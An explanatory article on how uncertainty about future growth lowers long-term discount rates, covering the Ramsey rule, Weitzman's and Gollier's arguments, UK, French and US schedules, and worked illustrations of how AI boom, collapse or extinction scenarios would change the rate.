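# Growth uncertainty and long-term discount rates when AI may bring a boom or a bust

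## Why does uncertainty lower the discount rate for the distant future?

A discount rate measures how much less a future benefit counts than the same benefit today. Governments and firms use it to compare present costs with future benefits. When the benefits are a century away, the choice of rate often determines whether a project looks worthwhile. Much of the theory for such long horizons comes from work on climate change, nuclear waste and other slow environmental problems. It applies equally to a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up growth enormously, disappoint, or do great damage, because it concerns what a planner should do when nobody knows how rich later generations will be.

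The discount factor is the value today of one unit of consumption delivered at a given future date. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that value shrinks as the date moves further away, and economists working on long horizons state it in real terms, after inflation. Because the rate compounds, even a small one greatly reduces the value of distant benefits. Gollier (2024) shows in *Discounting* that at 5% a year, a sure benefit of 100 is worth 95.24 today if it arrives next year and 0.76 if it arrives in a century. A "sure" benefit is the same amount whatever happens to the economy, and the rate used to discount it is the risk-free discount rate.

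### Why expected wealth is a reason to discount

An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. In economic terms, marginal utility, the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption, falls as people grow richer. Gollier links this to discounting by imagining two people, John and Croesus, with Croesus consuming twice as much as John. A policy takes one dollar from John and gives a larger sum to Croesus. Suppose people who do not know which of the two they will be accept the policy only if Croesus receives at least four dollars. Now let John be the present generation and Croesus a later one. In an economy growing at 2% a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so four dollars in 35 years are worth one dollar today, which implies a discount rate of 4%.

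The general version needs one parameter, γ (gamma), which measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. At γ = 2, doubling consumption divides marginal utility by four, as in the story of John and Croesus. If consumption per person grows at rate g, marginal utility shrinks at rate γ × g. Adding δ (delta), the rate at which a planner discounts future welfare itself, gives the Ramsey rule:

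discount rate = δ + γ × g

With δ = 0, γ = 2 and consumption growth of 2%, the discount rate is 4%. If consumption were shrinking, the rate could turn negative, since the beneficiaries would be poorer than the people who pay.

All of these inputs can be disputed, and γ = 2 is towards the upper end of what many specialists now recommend. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on the subject. Their median answer for γ was 1 and the mean was 1.35. At γ = 1, the example above gives 2% instead of 4%.

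The argument over δ is older and more openly ethical. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician for whom the rule is named, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) and blamed it on a weak imagination. He also insisted on separating the discounting of welfare from the discounting of money. A planner with δ = 0 can therefore still discount dollars at 4%, because later people count fully but are likely to need the dollar less. Thirteen economists considered the question in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2014). "Many—but not all" of them agreed with Ramsey, with a possible exception for the chance that future generations will not exist. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, for instance, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human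 extinction.

Zero is the most common value that specialists choose for the rate of pure time preference, but they are far from a consensus. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, 38% chose a value between 0 and 0.1%, while the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. These results did not support the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's earlier report of a broad consensus for a value at or near zero. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, written for the UK finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) judged both 0 and 0.5% plausible and recommended keeping 0.5%.

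The discount rate can also be based on market returns. If a safe investment elsewhere turns one dollar into four over 35 years, it makes little sense to accept less from a public project of equal length and safety. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, describe a long-standing split between economists who use market returns in this way and those who derive the rate from an explicit view of social welfare. Arrow and colleagues point out that the two methods give the same rate in a textbook economy that saves the ideal amount. In real economies, the two rates may differ. Under either method, fast growth tends to go with a high rate and slow growth with a low one, so anyone unsure about growth over the next two centuries is also unsure about the rate.

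### Weitzman's argument

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that when the discount rate is uncertain, one should average the possible discount factors rather than the possible rates. He showed that discounting at the average rate undervalues the distant future, by a margin that grows with the horizon.

Weitzman started from an unease about constant discount rates that he thought most economists shared. At a constant 4%, a catastrophe four centuries away should matter about 1/55 as much as one three centuries away, yet he observed that almost nobody feels that way about events so remote.

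His model has a handful of ingredients. The future follows one of several scenarios, and scenario j has probability p_j. Each scenario has its own path for the discount rate, which begins close to today's rate and settles eventually at a long-run level r_j. Compounding along that path gives the scenario's own discount factor a_j(t), the value today of a dollar at date t if that scenario comes true. With a constant rate this is simply e^(−r_j t). The investor has to commit money before learning which scenario is the real one, so a sure dollar at date t is worth the average of these values, weighted by probability:

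A(t) = p_1 a_1(t) + p_2 a_2(t) + … + p_n a_n(t)

Weitzman called A(t) the certainty-equivalent discount factor. The certainty-equivalent rate is the single rate that reproduces it.

To see how that rate changes over time, he asked how fast A(t) shrinks at a given date. This rate of decline is again an average of the scenario rates, but the weights change over time. The weight on scenario j is p_j a_j(t) / A(t), its share of the total present value. Today every discount factor equals one, so the weights equal the probabilities and the rate is the probability-weighted mean. After that, compounding shrinks the discount factors faster in high-rate scenarios than in low-rate ones. Relative to the scenario with the lowest rate, r_min, the weight of any other scenario eventually falls in proportion to e^(−(r_j − r_min)t). This goes to zero, so the average rate approaches r_min.

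The limit does not depend on the probabilities of the scenarios, provided the low-rate scenario has some chance of happening. The probabilities affect how long the convergence takes, but often by less than one might guess. Suppose the rate has a one-in-ten chance of being 1% and will otherwise be 7%. The 1% scenario then accounts for more than half of the present value of any sure benefit due after about year 37 (own illustration).

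Weitzman also showed that when each scenario has a constant rate, the certainty-equivalent rate falls at any moment at a speed equal to the variance of the scenario rates, computed with the current weights. It therefore falls faster when the possible rates are more spread out.

Weitzman argued that the range of possible returns on capital is wide because future technology is so hard to foresee. People in 1900 could hardly have imagined computers, he reasoned, and people in 1998 were no better placed to imagine the century ahead. He described one future in which an unknown "photon-based technology" replaces electronics and brings enormous progress and a clean environment. In another, people feel crowded and polluted, and are disappointed that innovation has not matched the pace of the two centuries after 1800. These futures imply very different returns on capital. His other sources of doubt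 included international relations, the state of the environment and how far returns diminish as capital accumulates.

### A worked example

Suppose the discount rate is either 1% or 7%, each with probability one half. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) uses the same two rates. Under the Ramsey rule with δ = 0 and γ = 2, they would correspond to growth of 0.5% and 3.5% a year.

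A guaranteed payment of $1 million due in 100 years is worth about $368,000 today if the discount rate is 1%, and about $900 if it is 7%. The average of these two values is $184,000, about ten times the $18,000 given by discounting at the mean rate of 4%. Nearly all of the average comes from the 1% scenario, so it would hardly change if the higher rate were 10% or 20% instead of 7%. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. Because the discount factor is a curved (convex) function of the rate, the average of the factors exceeds the factor at the average rate.

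The decline looks different depending on whether one reports the average rate, which discounts from year t back to today, or the forward rate, which discounts from one future year to the year before.

*Own illustration: rates of 1% and 7%, equally likely, with continuous compounding*

| Years ahead | Average rate | Forward rate | Value today of $1 million | Value at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
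| 1 | 3.96% | 3.96% | $961,000 | $961,000 |
| 10 | 3.56% | 3.17% | $701,000 | $670,000 |
| 50 | 2.29% | 1.29% | $318,000 | $135,000 |
| 100 | 1.69% | 1.02% | $184,000 | $18,300 |
| 200 | 1.35% | 1.00% | $67,700 | $335 |
| 400 | 1.17% | 1.00% | $9,160 | $0.11 |

The average rate falls more slowly than the forward rate because it is the mean of all the forward rates between now and year t, including the high early ones. By year 100 the forward rate has almost reached its floor, while the average rate is still well above it. The same gap appears in official schedules. Freeman and Groom recommend forward rates for ordinary UK public projects of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. A benefit due in 100 years would then be discounted at an average rate of about 2.6%, compared with the forward rate of 2.25% at that date.

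Weitzman's result concerns the very long run, where the average and forward rates converge. Readers who confuse the two rates can take his title to promise more than that, but a distant benefit is still subject to ordinary discounting in the years before then. He illustrated this with a variant in which the rate is known until some date T and uncertain only afterwards, so the known rate applies in full up to T. If the rate were fixed at 4% for 50 years and only then split into 1% or 7%, a million dollars due in year 150 would be worth about $25,000 today. With the split starting now it would be worth about $112,000, and at a constant 4% about $2,500 (own illustration). The present value therefore depends heavily on when the scenarios begin to diverge, even though the limiting rate is the same whether they split now or in 50 years.

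### What the argument assumes

Weitzman required the long-run rate in every scenario to be zero or higher. The algebra would still lead to the lowest rate if that rate were negative, but the discount factor would then grow with time, making a sure dollar worth more today the later it arrived, without limit. Falling consumption can make the rate negative. With γ = 2 and δ = 0, a decline of 1% a year gives a Ramsey rate of −2%. Ramsey conceded in 1928 that wars and earthquakes might make the rate of interest negative, since they destroy the principal along with the interest, and he regarded this as the most serious omission from his theory.

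For the discount rate to decline, the differences between scenarios also have to last. If a fresh coin toss chose between 1% and 7% each year, instead of one toss settling the rate for good, high and low years would largely cancel out. The million dollars due in a century would then be worth about $19,000, barely more than at the mean rate (own illustration). Cropper and colleagues explain that independent yearly shocks leave the certainty-equivalent rate constant, and that it declines only if shocks persist. Weitzman had two replies to the worry that rates drift back to some normal level. First, nobody knows what that level is, and this uncertainty is permanent from today's standpoint. Second, if rates return to normal only very slowly, his result should hold approximately for the coming centuries even if it fails over millennia.

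Finally, the project must be small relative to the world economy, and its payoff must be uncorrelated with which scenario comes true, because correlation can greatly change its value. A project that pays two million dollars in 100 years in the 7% scenario and nothing in the 1% scenario has the same expected payoff as the sure million, but it is worth only about $900 today. If it paid the two million only in the 1% scenario, it would be worth about $368,000 (own illustration). Weitzman noted that the formulas can be adapted to correlated payoffs, though the mathematics becomes more complicated.

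Weitzman took the rate in each scenario as given instead of modeling the economy that generates it. This keeps the proof short but leaves out who gains and how rich they are. Gollier's derivation from uncertain growth supplies that account, and it bears on a dispute that Weitzman's paper started over whether to average present values, as he did, or the future values that money invested today would reach.

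## How far should the rate fall, and under what conditions?

When later generations' consumption is uncertain, a planner has to ask how much an extra dollar would help them on average across the levels of consumption they might have. Gollier starts from this question to derive how far uncertainty lowers the discount rate. The reduction is tiny under some assumptions about growth and unlimited under others.

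### Prudence and the extended Ramsey rule

Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate if people are prudent. *Discounting an Uncertain Future* (Gollier and Rochet, 1998) defines prudence as a willingness to save more when future income becomes riskier. A prudent person's marginal utility falls steeply at low consumption and more gently at high consumption, so a drop in consumption raises the value of an extra dollar by more than an equal gain lowers it.

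In the story of John and Croesus, consumption was certain to double in 35 years, and a sure dollar at that date was worth 25 cents today. Suppose instead that consumption is equally likely to stay at today's level or triple. Mean consumption is the same, but the sure dollar is worth 56 cents today and the discount rate is 1.7% instead of 4% (own illustration). Risk aversion alone would not produce this result, because both cases would give the same rate if marginal utility fell along a straight line.

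When growth varies from year to year around a known mean, and each year is independent of the last, the effect takes a simple form called the extended Ramsey rule:

risk-free discount rate = δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

Here μ (mu) is mean growth and σ (sigma) is its yearly volatility (standard deviation). The formula assumes that growth, measured in logarithms, follows a normal distribution. The last term is the precautionary effect.

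Arrow and colleagues apply the rule to US consumption between 1889 and 1978, when growth averaged 1.8% a year with a volatility of 3.6%. With δ = 0 and γ = 2, the rate falls from 3.6% to 3.34%, a correction of only 0.26 percentage points. In *On the Underestimation of the Precautionary Effect in Discounting*, Gollier (2011) gets 0.39 points from the same data because he treats 1.8% as the growth of expected consumption, which changes γ² in the formula to γ(γ + 1).

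The US may be too calm an example. Across 190 countries between 1969 and 2010, Gollier found an average correction of about one percentage point. He then used the differences between countries' growth records to measure the long-run uncertainty facing any one country. This gave a correction of 3.8 points and a discount rate of 0.7% for horizons beyond 40 years. The calculation assumes that even a rich, stable country could go on to grow as any country in the sample did over those four decades, including Liberia or China. That probably overstates the risk for some countries, but relying only on a country's own record may understate it if its recent decades were quiet.

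The correction also grows when bad outcomes bring people close to subsistence. Gollier and Rochet used French growth over 20-year periods, which averaged 48% with a standard deviation of 36%, and set subsistence at half of current consumption. In one of their examples, the discount rate is 3.42% if growth is certain, 2.45% if the bad outcome is 20 years without growth, and 2.19% if the bad outcome is a 10% decline. The mean and variance of growth are the same in both uncertain scenarios.

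### Why persistence matters

If yearly shocks to growth are independent, the discount rate is the same at every horizon, because the variance of total growth rises in proportion to time. The same is true of independent shocks to interest rates. The precautionary effect per year increases with the horizon only if shocks persist, as Gollier (2008) shows in *Discounting with fat-tailed economic growth*.

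Growth deviations in ordinary business cycles persist a little. If 30% of one year's deviation from normal growth carries over into the next, the long-run precautionary effect is about twice the short-run effect, or roughly half a percentage point on the US figures. Such deviations fade too quickly to make the discount rate for year 200 much different from the rate for year 50.

Gollier also used a model of US growth in which the economy switches between a normal state, growing at 2.25% a year, and a rare slump, shrinking at 6.78%. If the economy starts in the normal state, the discount rate falls from 4.3% to 3.4% as the horizon extends to a century. If it starts in the slump, the rate rises with the horizon, because the economy will probably have recovered by the later dates. Persistent shocks therefore don't always produce a declining schedule.

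The discount rate falls further when the mean growth rate itself is uncertain. Suppose mean growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and δ = 0, γ = 2 and σ = 3.6%. Arrow and colleagues report that the average discount rate falls from 3.8% today to 2% after 300 years. The formula gives a slightly lower starting rate of 3.7%, which falls to 2.9% after 50 years and 2.4% after 100 (own illustration). The argument has the same structure as Weitzman's from 1998, but the scenarios concern growth, and the low rate applies in the one where people are poorer.

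Gollier explains the result through learning. Several years of slow growth would lead people to expect slow growth to continue, so, seen from today, good and bad years tend to cluster. In an example from his 2024 survey, growth each year is either 2% or −1%. If the chance of a bad year is known to be one half, two bad years in a row have a probability of 25%. If the chance is either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which, the probability rises to 41%. The risk for a single year stays the same, so the short-term rate does too. Arrow and colleagues cite a general proof in Gollier's 2012 book, *Pricing the Planet's Future*, that positively correlated growth shocks make the rate decline for prudent people with a constant γ.

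With only two possible growth rates, the discount rate has a floor. It has none if beliefs about mean growth follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. With δ = 0, the average rate for a benefit t years away is then:

γμ₀ − ½γ²(σ² + σ₀²t)

The rate falls in a straight line forever. If γ = 2, σ = 3.6%, and mean growth is uncertain, with an expected value of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the rate reaches zero after about 187 years. A guaranteed dollar in 300 years would be worth about $880 today (own illustration).

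The $880 is troubling because most of it comes from scenarios in which consumption shrinks by around 4% a year for three centuries, to less than a hundred-thousandth of today's level. A normal distribution gives some probability to every negative growth rate, however extreme. Growth this low is six standard deviations below the mean and has a probability of about one in a billion (own illustration). The result therefore depends on the exact shape of a tail that no data can determine, and on the marginal utility of people with almost nothing.

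Gollier's 2008 paper similarly criticizes a model in which Weitzman let volatility, instead of mean growth, take arbitrarily high values. An upper limit on volatility implies a lower limit on the discount rate. When Gollier assumed a one-in-nineteen chance that the variance of growth is ten times its historical level, the rate fell from 3.34% to 1.01% and no further. How far the rate falls thus depends largely on the worst lasting scenario that the analyst includes.

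### Averaging economists' opinions

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) instead asked economists what real interest rate they would use to discount the costs and benefits of climate projects, and 2,160 replied. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 3%. He then averaged the discount factors these answers implied.

The answers closely matched a gamma distribution, a curve that covers only positive numbers and has a long tail to the right. With mean m and standard deviation s, such a distribution gives a forward rate after t years of m / (1 + ts²/m). The rate starts at 4%, reaches 1.2% after a century and approaches zero. Weitzman simplified it into steps:

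| Years ahead | Forward rate |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 4% |
| 6–25 | 3% |
| 26–75 | 2% |
| 76–300 | 1% |
| More than 300 | 0% |

The floor of zero comes from the fitted curve, not the answers themselves. If the raw answers were averaged instead, a single economist who chose −3% could make a sure dollar more than about 256 years from now worth more than a dollar today (own illustration). *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls the method's long-run result a "dictatorship of the patient".

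Whether that is a defect depends on why the economists disagreed. One may choose 1% because she expects slow growth, and another because he gives future welfare full weight. Arrow and colleagues, who included Weitzman, distinguish between these reasons. Slow growth is a possible state of the world, and it makes sense to average over possible states. Seeing how the future turns out will not settle an ethical disagreement, so society needs another way to deal with it.

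Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that Weitzman's question allowed both readings. They worked out what each implies:

- **Ethical judgments.** More respondents only give a clearer picture of the disagreement. Weitzman's average can then be defended as the outcome of a hypothetical market between people with different views, under special assumptions. Majority voting would pick the median answer instead, and that gives a constant rate.
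- **Forecasts.** Each respondent adds information about the same future interest rate, so the planner's uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows. If the 2,160 forecasts were unbiased and fully independent, the average rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a point over 400 years (own illustration).

Experts read the same data and share many errors, so Freeman and Groom also tried much smaller numbers of effectively independent forecasters. Even with twelve, the 400-year rate was 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under gamma discounting. The social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from one more ton of emissions, was about three times as high under the ethical reading as under the forecasting reading with twelve experts.

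The survey by Drupp and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by asking about growth, time preference and γ separately. Its 2015 version covered 197 experts. Their median recommended discount rate was 2%, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

### Present values or future values?

In 1998, Weitzman averaged what a future dollar is worth today. Gollier pointed out in 2004 that one could instead average what a dollar invested today would grow to, which gives the opposite answer.

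In the earlier example, the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. If we average present values, a project that costs one dollar has to pay at least $5.42 in 100 years, which implies a discount rate of 1.69% a year. But a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to $2.72 at 1% or $1,097 at 7%, an average of $550. If the project has to match that average, the discount rate is 6.3% a year (own illustration). As the horizon lengthens, averaging future values pushes the discount rate towards the highest possible rate, while averaging present values pushes it towards the lowest. Economists call this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

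Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the conflict between averaging present values and averaging future values in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* Both simple averages treat a dollar as equally valuable in every scenario. The planner should instead weight each scenario by its probability times the marginal utility of consumption, using marginal utility today for present values and marginal utility at date t for future values. A person who saves optimally values a dollar today exactly as much as the amount it will grow to, in whichever scenario comes true. If the return in scenario i is r_i, marginal utility today therefore equals e^(r_i t) times marginal utility at date t, so the two methods always agree when these weights are used.

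The numbers are easiest to follow with logarithmic utility (γ = 1). People then consume the same amount today whatever the return, so the weights for present values remain one half each, and the required payoff remains $5.42. A century later, consumption is about 400 times higher in the 7% scenario than in the 1% scenario, so an extra dollar adds far less utility there. The weights for future values therefore become 99.75% for the 1% scenario and 0.25% for the 7% scenario, and the weighted average of $2.72 and $1,097 is also $5.42 (own illustration).

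Weitzman's original formula is exact only in this logarithmic case. For other values of γ, people adjust their consumption as soon as they learn the return, which changes the weights. At γ = 2 and δ = 0, they would immediately consume seven times as much in the 7% scenario as in the 1% scenario, and the discount rate would start at about 1.1% instead of 4% (own illustration). This jump is an artefact of assuming that people learn all future returns at once. The more robust result is that the properly weighted rate declines towards the lowest return as long as differences in returns are permanent.

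### Agreement and time consistency

The thirteen economists in Arrow and colleagues' group included Weitzman, Gollier and William Nordhaus, who had sharply criticised the low rate in Stern's climate review. They agreed that theory provides "compelling arguments" for a declining rate and that US regulators should seriously consider one. They disagreed on the numbers. Some wanted to estimate γ from financial markets, while others objected that investors' choices are not evidence of what trade-offs between generations are fair. They also did not settle whether to base a schedule on the Ramsey rule or on the history of interest rates, which they considered less elegant in theory but easier to estimate.

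A common objection to declining rates is that they make plans inconsistent over time. Under Weitzman's 2001 schedule, the forward rate between years 50 and 51 is 2%, so a project that will cost $1.00 in year 50 and return $1.03 a year later looks worthwhile today. If the government still uses the same schedule in 50 years, it will discount that return at 4% and reject the project, even though only the date has changed (own illustration).

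Arrow and colleagues reply that the problem does not arise if the planner discounts welfare at a constant rate and the discount rate declines only because growth is uncertain. By year 50, people will have seen 50 more years of growth and will have new estimates. They may still cancel the project, but they would do so because of what they had learned, and a sensible plan allows for that. Governments must therefore update their discount rate schedules as evidence arrives, which the group concedes may rarely happen in practice.

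### Estimates from interest rates

*Discounting the distant future* (Newell and Pizer, 2003) uses two centuries of US government bond yields to estimate how persistent changes in interest rates are. It compares a random walk, in which each change is permanent on average, with a model in which rates drift back to a long-run mean. Starting from 4%, the forward rate falls to 2% after 100 years and 1% after 200 under the random walk, but takes 300 years to reach 2% under mean reversion.

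The choice between the models matters a great deal, but the data hardly settle it. Arrow and colleagues write that Newell and Pizer could reject mean reversion. But the estimate of persistence was 0.976 with a standard error of 0.11, which is compatible with either model, since a value of 1 means a random walk. According to a summary from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, the statistics neither confirm nor reject either model. One point in favour of the random walk is that the mean-reverting model, fitted to pre-1900 data, overpredicted interest rates in the early twentieth century.

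Arrow and colleagues compare estimates of the social cost of carbon under different models of the discount rate, holding the path of damages fixed. A constant 4% rate gives $10.70 per ton of carbon in 2013 dollars. The random walk model gives $19.50, and two later models of the same kind of data give $26.10 and $27.00. Accounting for uncertainty about interest rates therefore multiplies the estimate by 1.8 to 2.5, depending on the statistical model.

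### Government schedules

The UK adopted a declining schedule in 2003. It starts at 3.5%, drops to 3% after 30 years and falls in steps to 1% beyond 300 years. Cropper and colleagues trace the starting rate to the Ramsey rule, with British estimates of the welfare parameters (δ = 1.5%, γ = 1) and growth (2%). They trace the decline to Newell and Pizer's random walk model, which is based on American bond yields. The 2026 review for the UK finance ministry recommended a lower starting rate of 3% and a gentler decline.

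France's 2005 schedule set the discount rate at 4% for the first 30 years and 2% after that. These rates roughly fit δ = 1%, γ = 2 and a one-in-three chance that growth will average 0.5% instead of 2%. By 2024, according to Gollier's survey, France had moved to a risk-free rate of 1.2% for short horizons, plus a premium for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy. Many French evaluators find that premium hard to estimate and use 3.2% instead.

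The US long used constant discount rates. From 2003, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, asked agencies to use both 3% and 7%, with an optional lower rate for projects affecting future generations. In 2023 it cut the main rate to 2%, based on average real returns on government bonds over the previous 30 years. In January 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon in Executive Order 14154, as the Cato Institute reports. In Executive Order 14192, issued the same month, he directed the budget office to withdraw the 2023 guidance and reinstate the 2003 version.

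## What rate follows if AI may bring a boom, stagnation, collapse or extinction?

Official schedules draw on past growth and interest rates, which include no AI boom or collapse caused by AI. A planner can add those possibilities as scenarios and average the discount factors as before. The illustrations use γ = 2 and δ = 0 unless otherwise stated.

### Adding a boom

Suppose that without AI, consumption per person has an 80% chance of growing at 2% a year and a 20% chance of stagnating. A sure dollar in 100 years is worth about 2 cents today if consumption grows and a full dollar if it stagnates. The average is 21 cents, which implies a discount rate of 1.5% a year. For a benefit 30 years away, the rate is 2.7% (own illustration).

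If we add a 40% chance of a boom with 10% growth a year and shrink the other two probabilities in proportion, to 48% and 12%, mean growth rises to almost 5%. Putting that figure into the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 9.9%, while averaging the discount factors gives 4.4% at 30 years and 2.05% at 100. A sure million dollars in a century is worth about $129,000 today at the 2.05% rate, but $49 at 9.9% (own illustration).

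The boom has so little effect because its discount factor is already close to zero. Making the boom faster changes almost nothing, and this gives a general bound. Let b be the probability of the boom and A₀(t) the discount factor without it. If the boom takes its probability proportionally from the other scenarios, they keep a share 1 − b of their weight. The discount factor within the boom can't be negative, so the overall discount factor is at least (1 − b) × A₀(t). Since the average rate is minus the logarithm of the discount factor, divided by t:

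new average rate ≤ old average rate − ln(1 − b)/t

If the chance of a boom is b = 40%, the boom adds at most 1.7 percentage points to the discount rate at 30 years, 0.5 at 100 and 0.2 at 300. Even a 90% chance adds at most 2.3 points at 100 years. The forward rate at 100 years is about 0.3% with or without the boom, because stagnation dominates the average in both cases (own illustration).

The bound assumes that the boom's probability comes equally from the other scenarios. If AI instead replaced the whole 20% chance of stagnation with a boom, the 100-year rate would rise from 1.5% to 4.2% (own illustration). The discount rate for distant benefits therefore depends far more on the chance that AI prevents stagnation than on how fast a boom would be.

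### Collapse and extinction

If five percentage points of probability move from the boom to a collapse that permanently halves consumption, the average rates fall to 2.55% at 30 years and 1.1% at 100 years, below the rates without AI. If those five points move to extinction instead, the rates stay at 4.4% and 2.05%.

*Own illustration: risk-free average rates with γ = 2 and δ = 0*

| Scenarios | Rate at 30 years | Rate at 100 years | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
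|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: 80% growth at 2%, 20% stagnation | 2.7% | 1.5% | $215,000 |
| 40% boom | 4.4% | 2.05% | $129,000 |
| 35% boom, 5% survivable collapse | 2.55% | 1.1% | $329,000 |
| 35% boom, 5% extinction | 4.4% | 2.05% | $129,000 |

*In the last three rows, growth at 2% has a probability of 48% and stagnation 12%.*

Extinction and a boom both raise the discount rate by making a future dollar less valuable. After 30 years of 10% growth, people consume about 20 times as much as today, and an extra dollar does about 1/400 as much for them. After extinction, a dollar is worth nothing because nobody is left to use it. After a survivable collapse, however, an extra dollar does four times as much for the survivors as it does for people today. The effects are asymmetric because marginal utility cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit.

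In this example, a small chance of collapse cancels the effect of the boom. Moving 4.4 percentage points of probability from the boom to the collapse returns the 30-year rate to its level without AI, and 2.1 points are enough at 100 years. The result is sensitive to γ. At γ = 1, halving consumption only doubles marginal utility, and a 5% chance of collapse leaves the 30-year rate at 2.3%, still above the 1.5% without AI. A deeper collapse has a larger effect. At γ = 2, a 1% chance of losing 90% of consumption for good makes a sure future dollar worth more than a dollar today at any horizon (own illustration). The answer then depends on a scenario for which there are no data, as with the extreme tails of the normal distribution. It also assumes that the dollar would still arrive after such a collapse.

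Gollier shows that disasters can sharply lower the discount rate even when they come as independent yearly shocks. He starts with growth of 2%, a volatility of 3% and γ = 2, which give a risk-free discount rate of 3.82%. He then adds a 1% chance each year that consumption drops by half. Expected growth falls only to 1.33%, but the discount rate falls to 0.71%. If the 1% yearly risk were one of extinction instead, the rate would rise to about 4.8% (own illustration).

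This calibration implies a 63% chance of at least one halving within a century (own illustration), a much larger disaster risk than in the four-scenario example. Gollier finds the calibration attractive partly because it fits financial data. Real interest rates in the West have averaged around 1% over the last century or so, far below the 3.82% of the standard model, and stocks have earned much more than the model predicts. The economist Robert Barro showed that rare disasters could explain both facts. The fit suggests that people fear such disasters, but it doesn't establish how likely the disasters are.

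A slow decline can have a similar effect if it lasts. In another of Gollier's examples, growth has a 90% chance of being 2.33% forever and a 10% chance of being −1% forever. The discount rate is then 3.98% for a benefit next year and 0.29% for a benefit a century from now.

### How likely do experts think a boom is?

A 40% chance of 10% growth is far above what most surveyed economists expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, compared forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US growth of only 2.5%. Government and private baseline forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

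The survey also asked about a rapid scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, with a median growth forecast of 3.5% if it happens. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, AI experts' median forecast for the scenario was higher, at 3.7% growth by 2030 and 5.3% by 2050. The experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about whether it would arrive.

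These medians don't show two peaks, one at ordinary growth and one at explosive growth. But a median can hide a minority with extreme views, and some people in the AI industry hold such views. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the economist Basil Halperin says people in San Francisco are investing tens of billions of dollars because they believe something like another Industrial Revolution will come soon. His benchmark for such a change is growth of about 30% a year. The survey behind these medians ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to beSpacific, so the answers also predate most of the AI progress of 2026.

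The economists' numbers would raise the discount rate modestly. Replacing the 40% boom in the example with a 14% chance of 3.5% growth would give a 30-year rate of 3.1% and a 100-year rate of 1.7%, compared with 2.7% and 1.5% without AI (own illustration, treating GDP growth as growth in consumption per person).

### Do real interest rates reveal what investors expect?

One can look at long-term bond prices instead of asking experts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 post that the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would raise real interest rates whether the technology went well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect aligned AI, which acts in line with human values, to make them much richer, or if they expect unaligned AI to kill everyone. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay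 higher interest.

The post works through an example with γ = 1 and δ = 1%. Growth is 1.8% until transformative AI arrives, and the yearly probability of arrival rises from 2% to 4%. When it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance of extinction. The 30-year real rate in this model is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if AI never arrives. Increasing the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% raises the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a dollar is worth almost nothing after either a boom or extinction.

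The yearly probabilities imply about a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years. Under the bound derived above, that chance could raise the average rate by at most 3.3 percentage points (own illustration). The model's increase of 3.1 points is close to that maximum.

When the post appeared, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%. In the post's model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have raised the 30-year rate by 13 percentage points. The post concluded that investors either thought transformative AI was unlikely or were making a very large mistake.

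Both halves of the argument have some support. In data on inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to precede faster growth. For extinction, the paper had to rely on evidence about individual risks of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. Neither kind of evidence comes from an economy growing at close to 30%. The paper also acknowledges that disasters that people survive are thought to lower real rates.

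The economist Philip Trammell objected that a low rate is also compatible with investors believing that growth could be either very fast or very slow. The post had tested a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, which reduced the increase in the 30-year rate from about three percentage points to 2.1. It had not tested falling consumption, which has a stronger effect. Rates also depend on investors' own consumption, so people who expect AI to make a few others rich may save more, even if they are sure that the economy will boom. Trammell concluded that low rates alone put no upper limit on the probability investors assign to explosive growth.

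One of the post's authors agreed that rates could reflect some chance of transformative AI and some chance of a new dark age, but thought a dark age unlikely. The probability needed to cancel the rise in the 30-year rate depends on γ. In the post's model, it would take about an 18% chance that consumption halves, with this probability coming from the AI scenarios. At γ = 2, it would take about 5% (own illustration). Trammell's objection is therefore strong if people are very averse to low consumption and much weaker if they are not.

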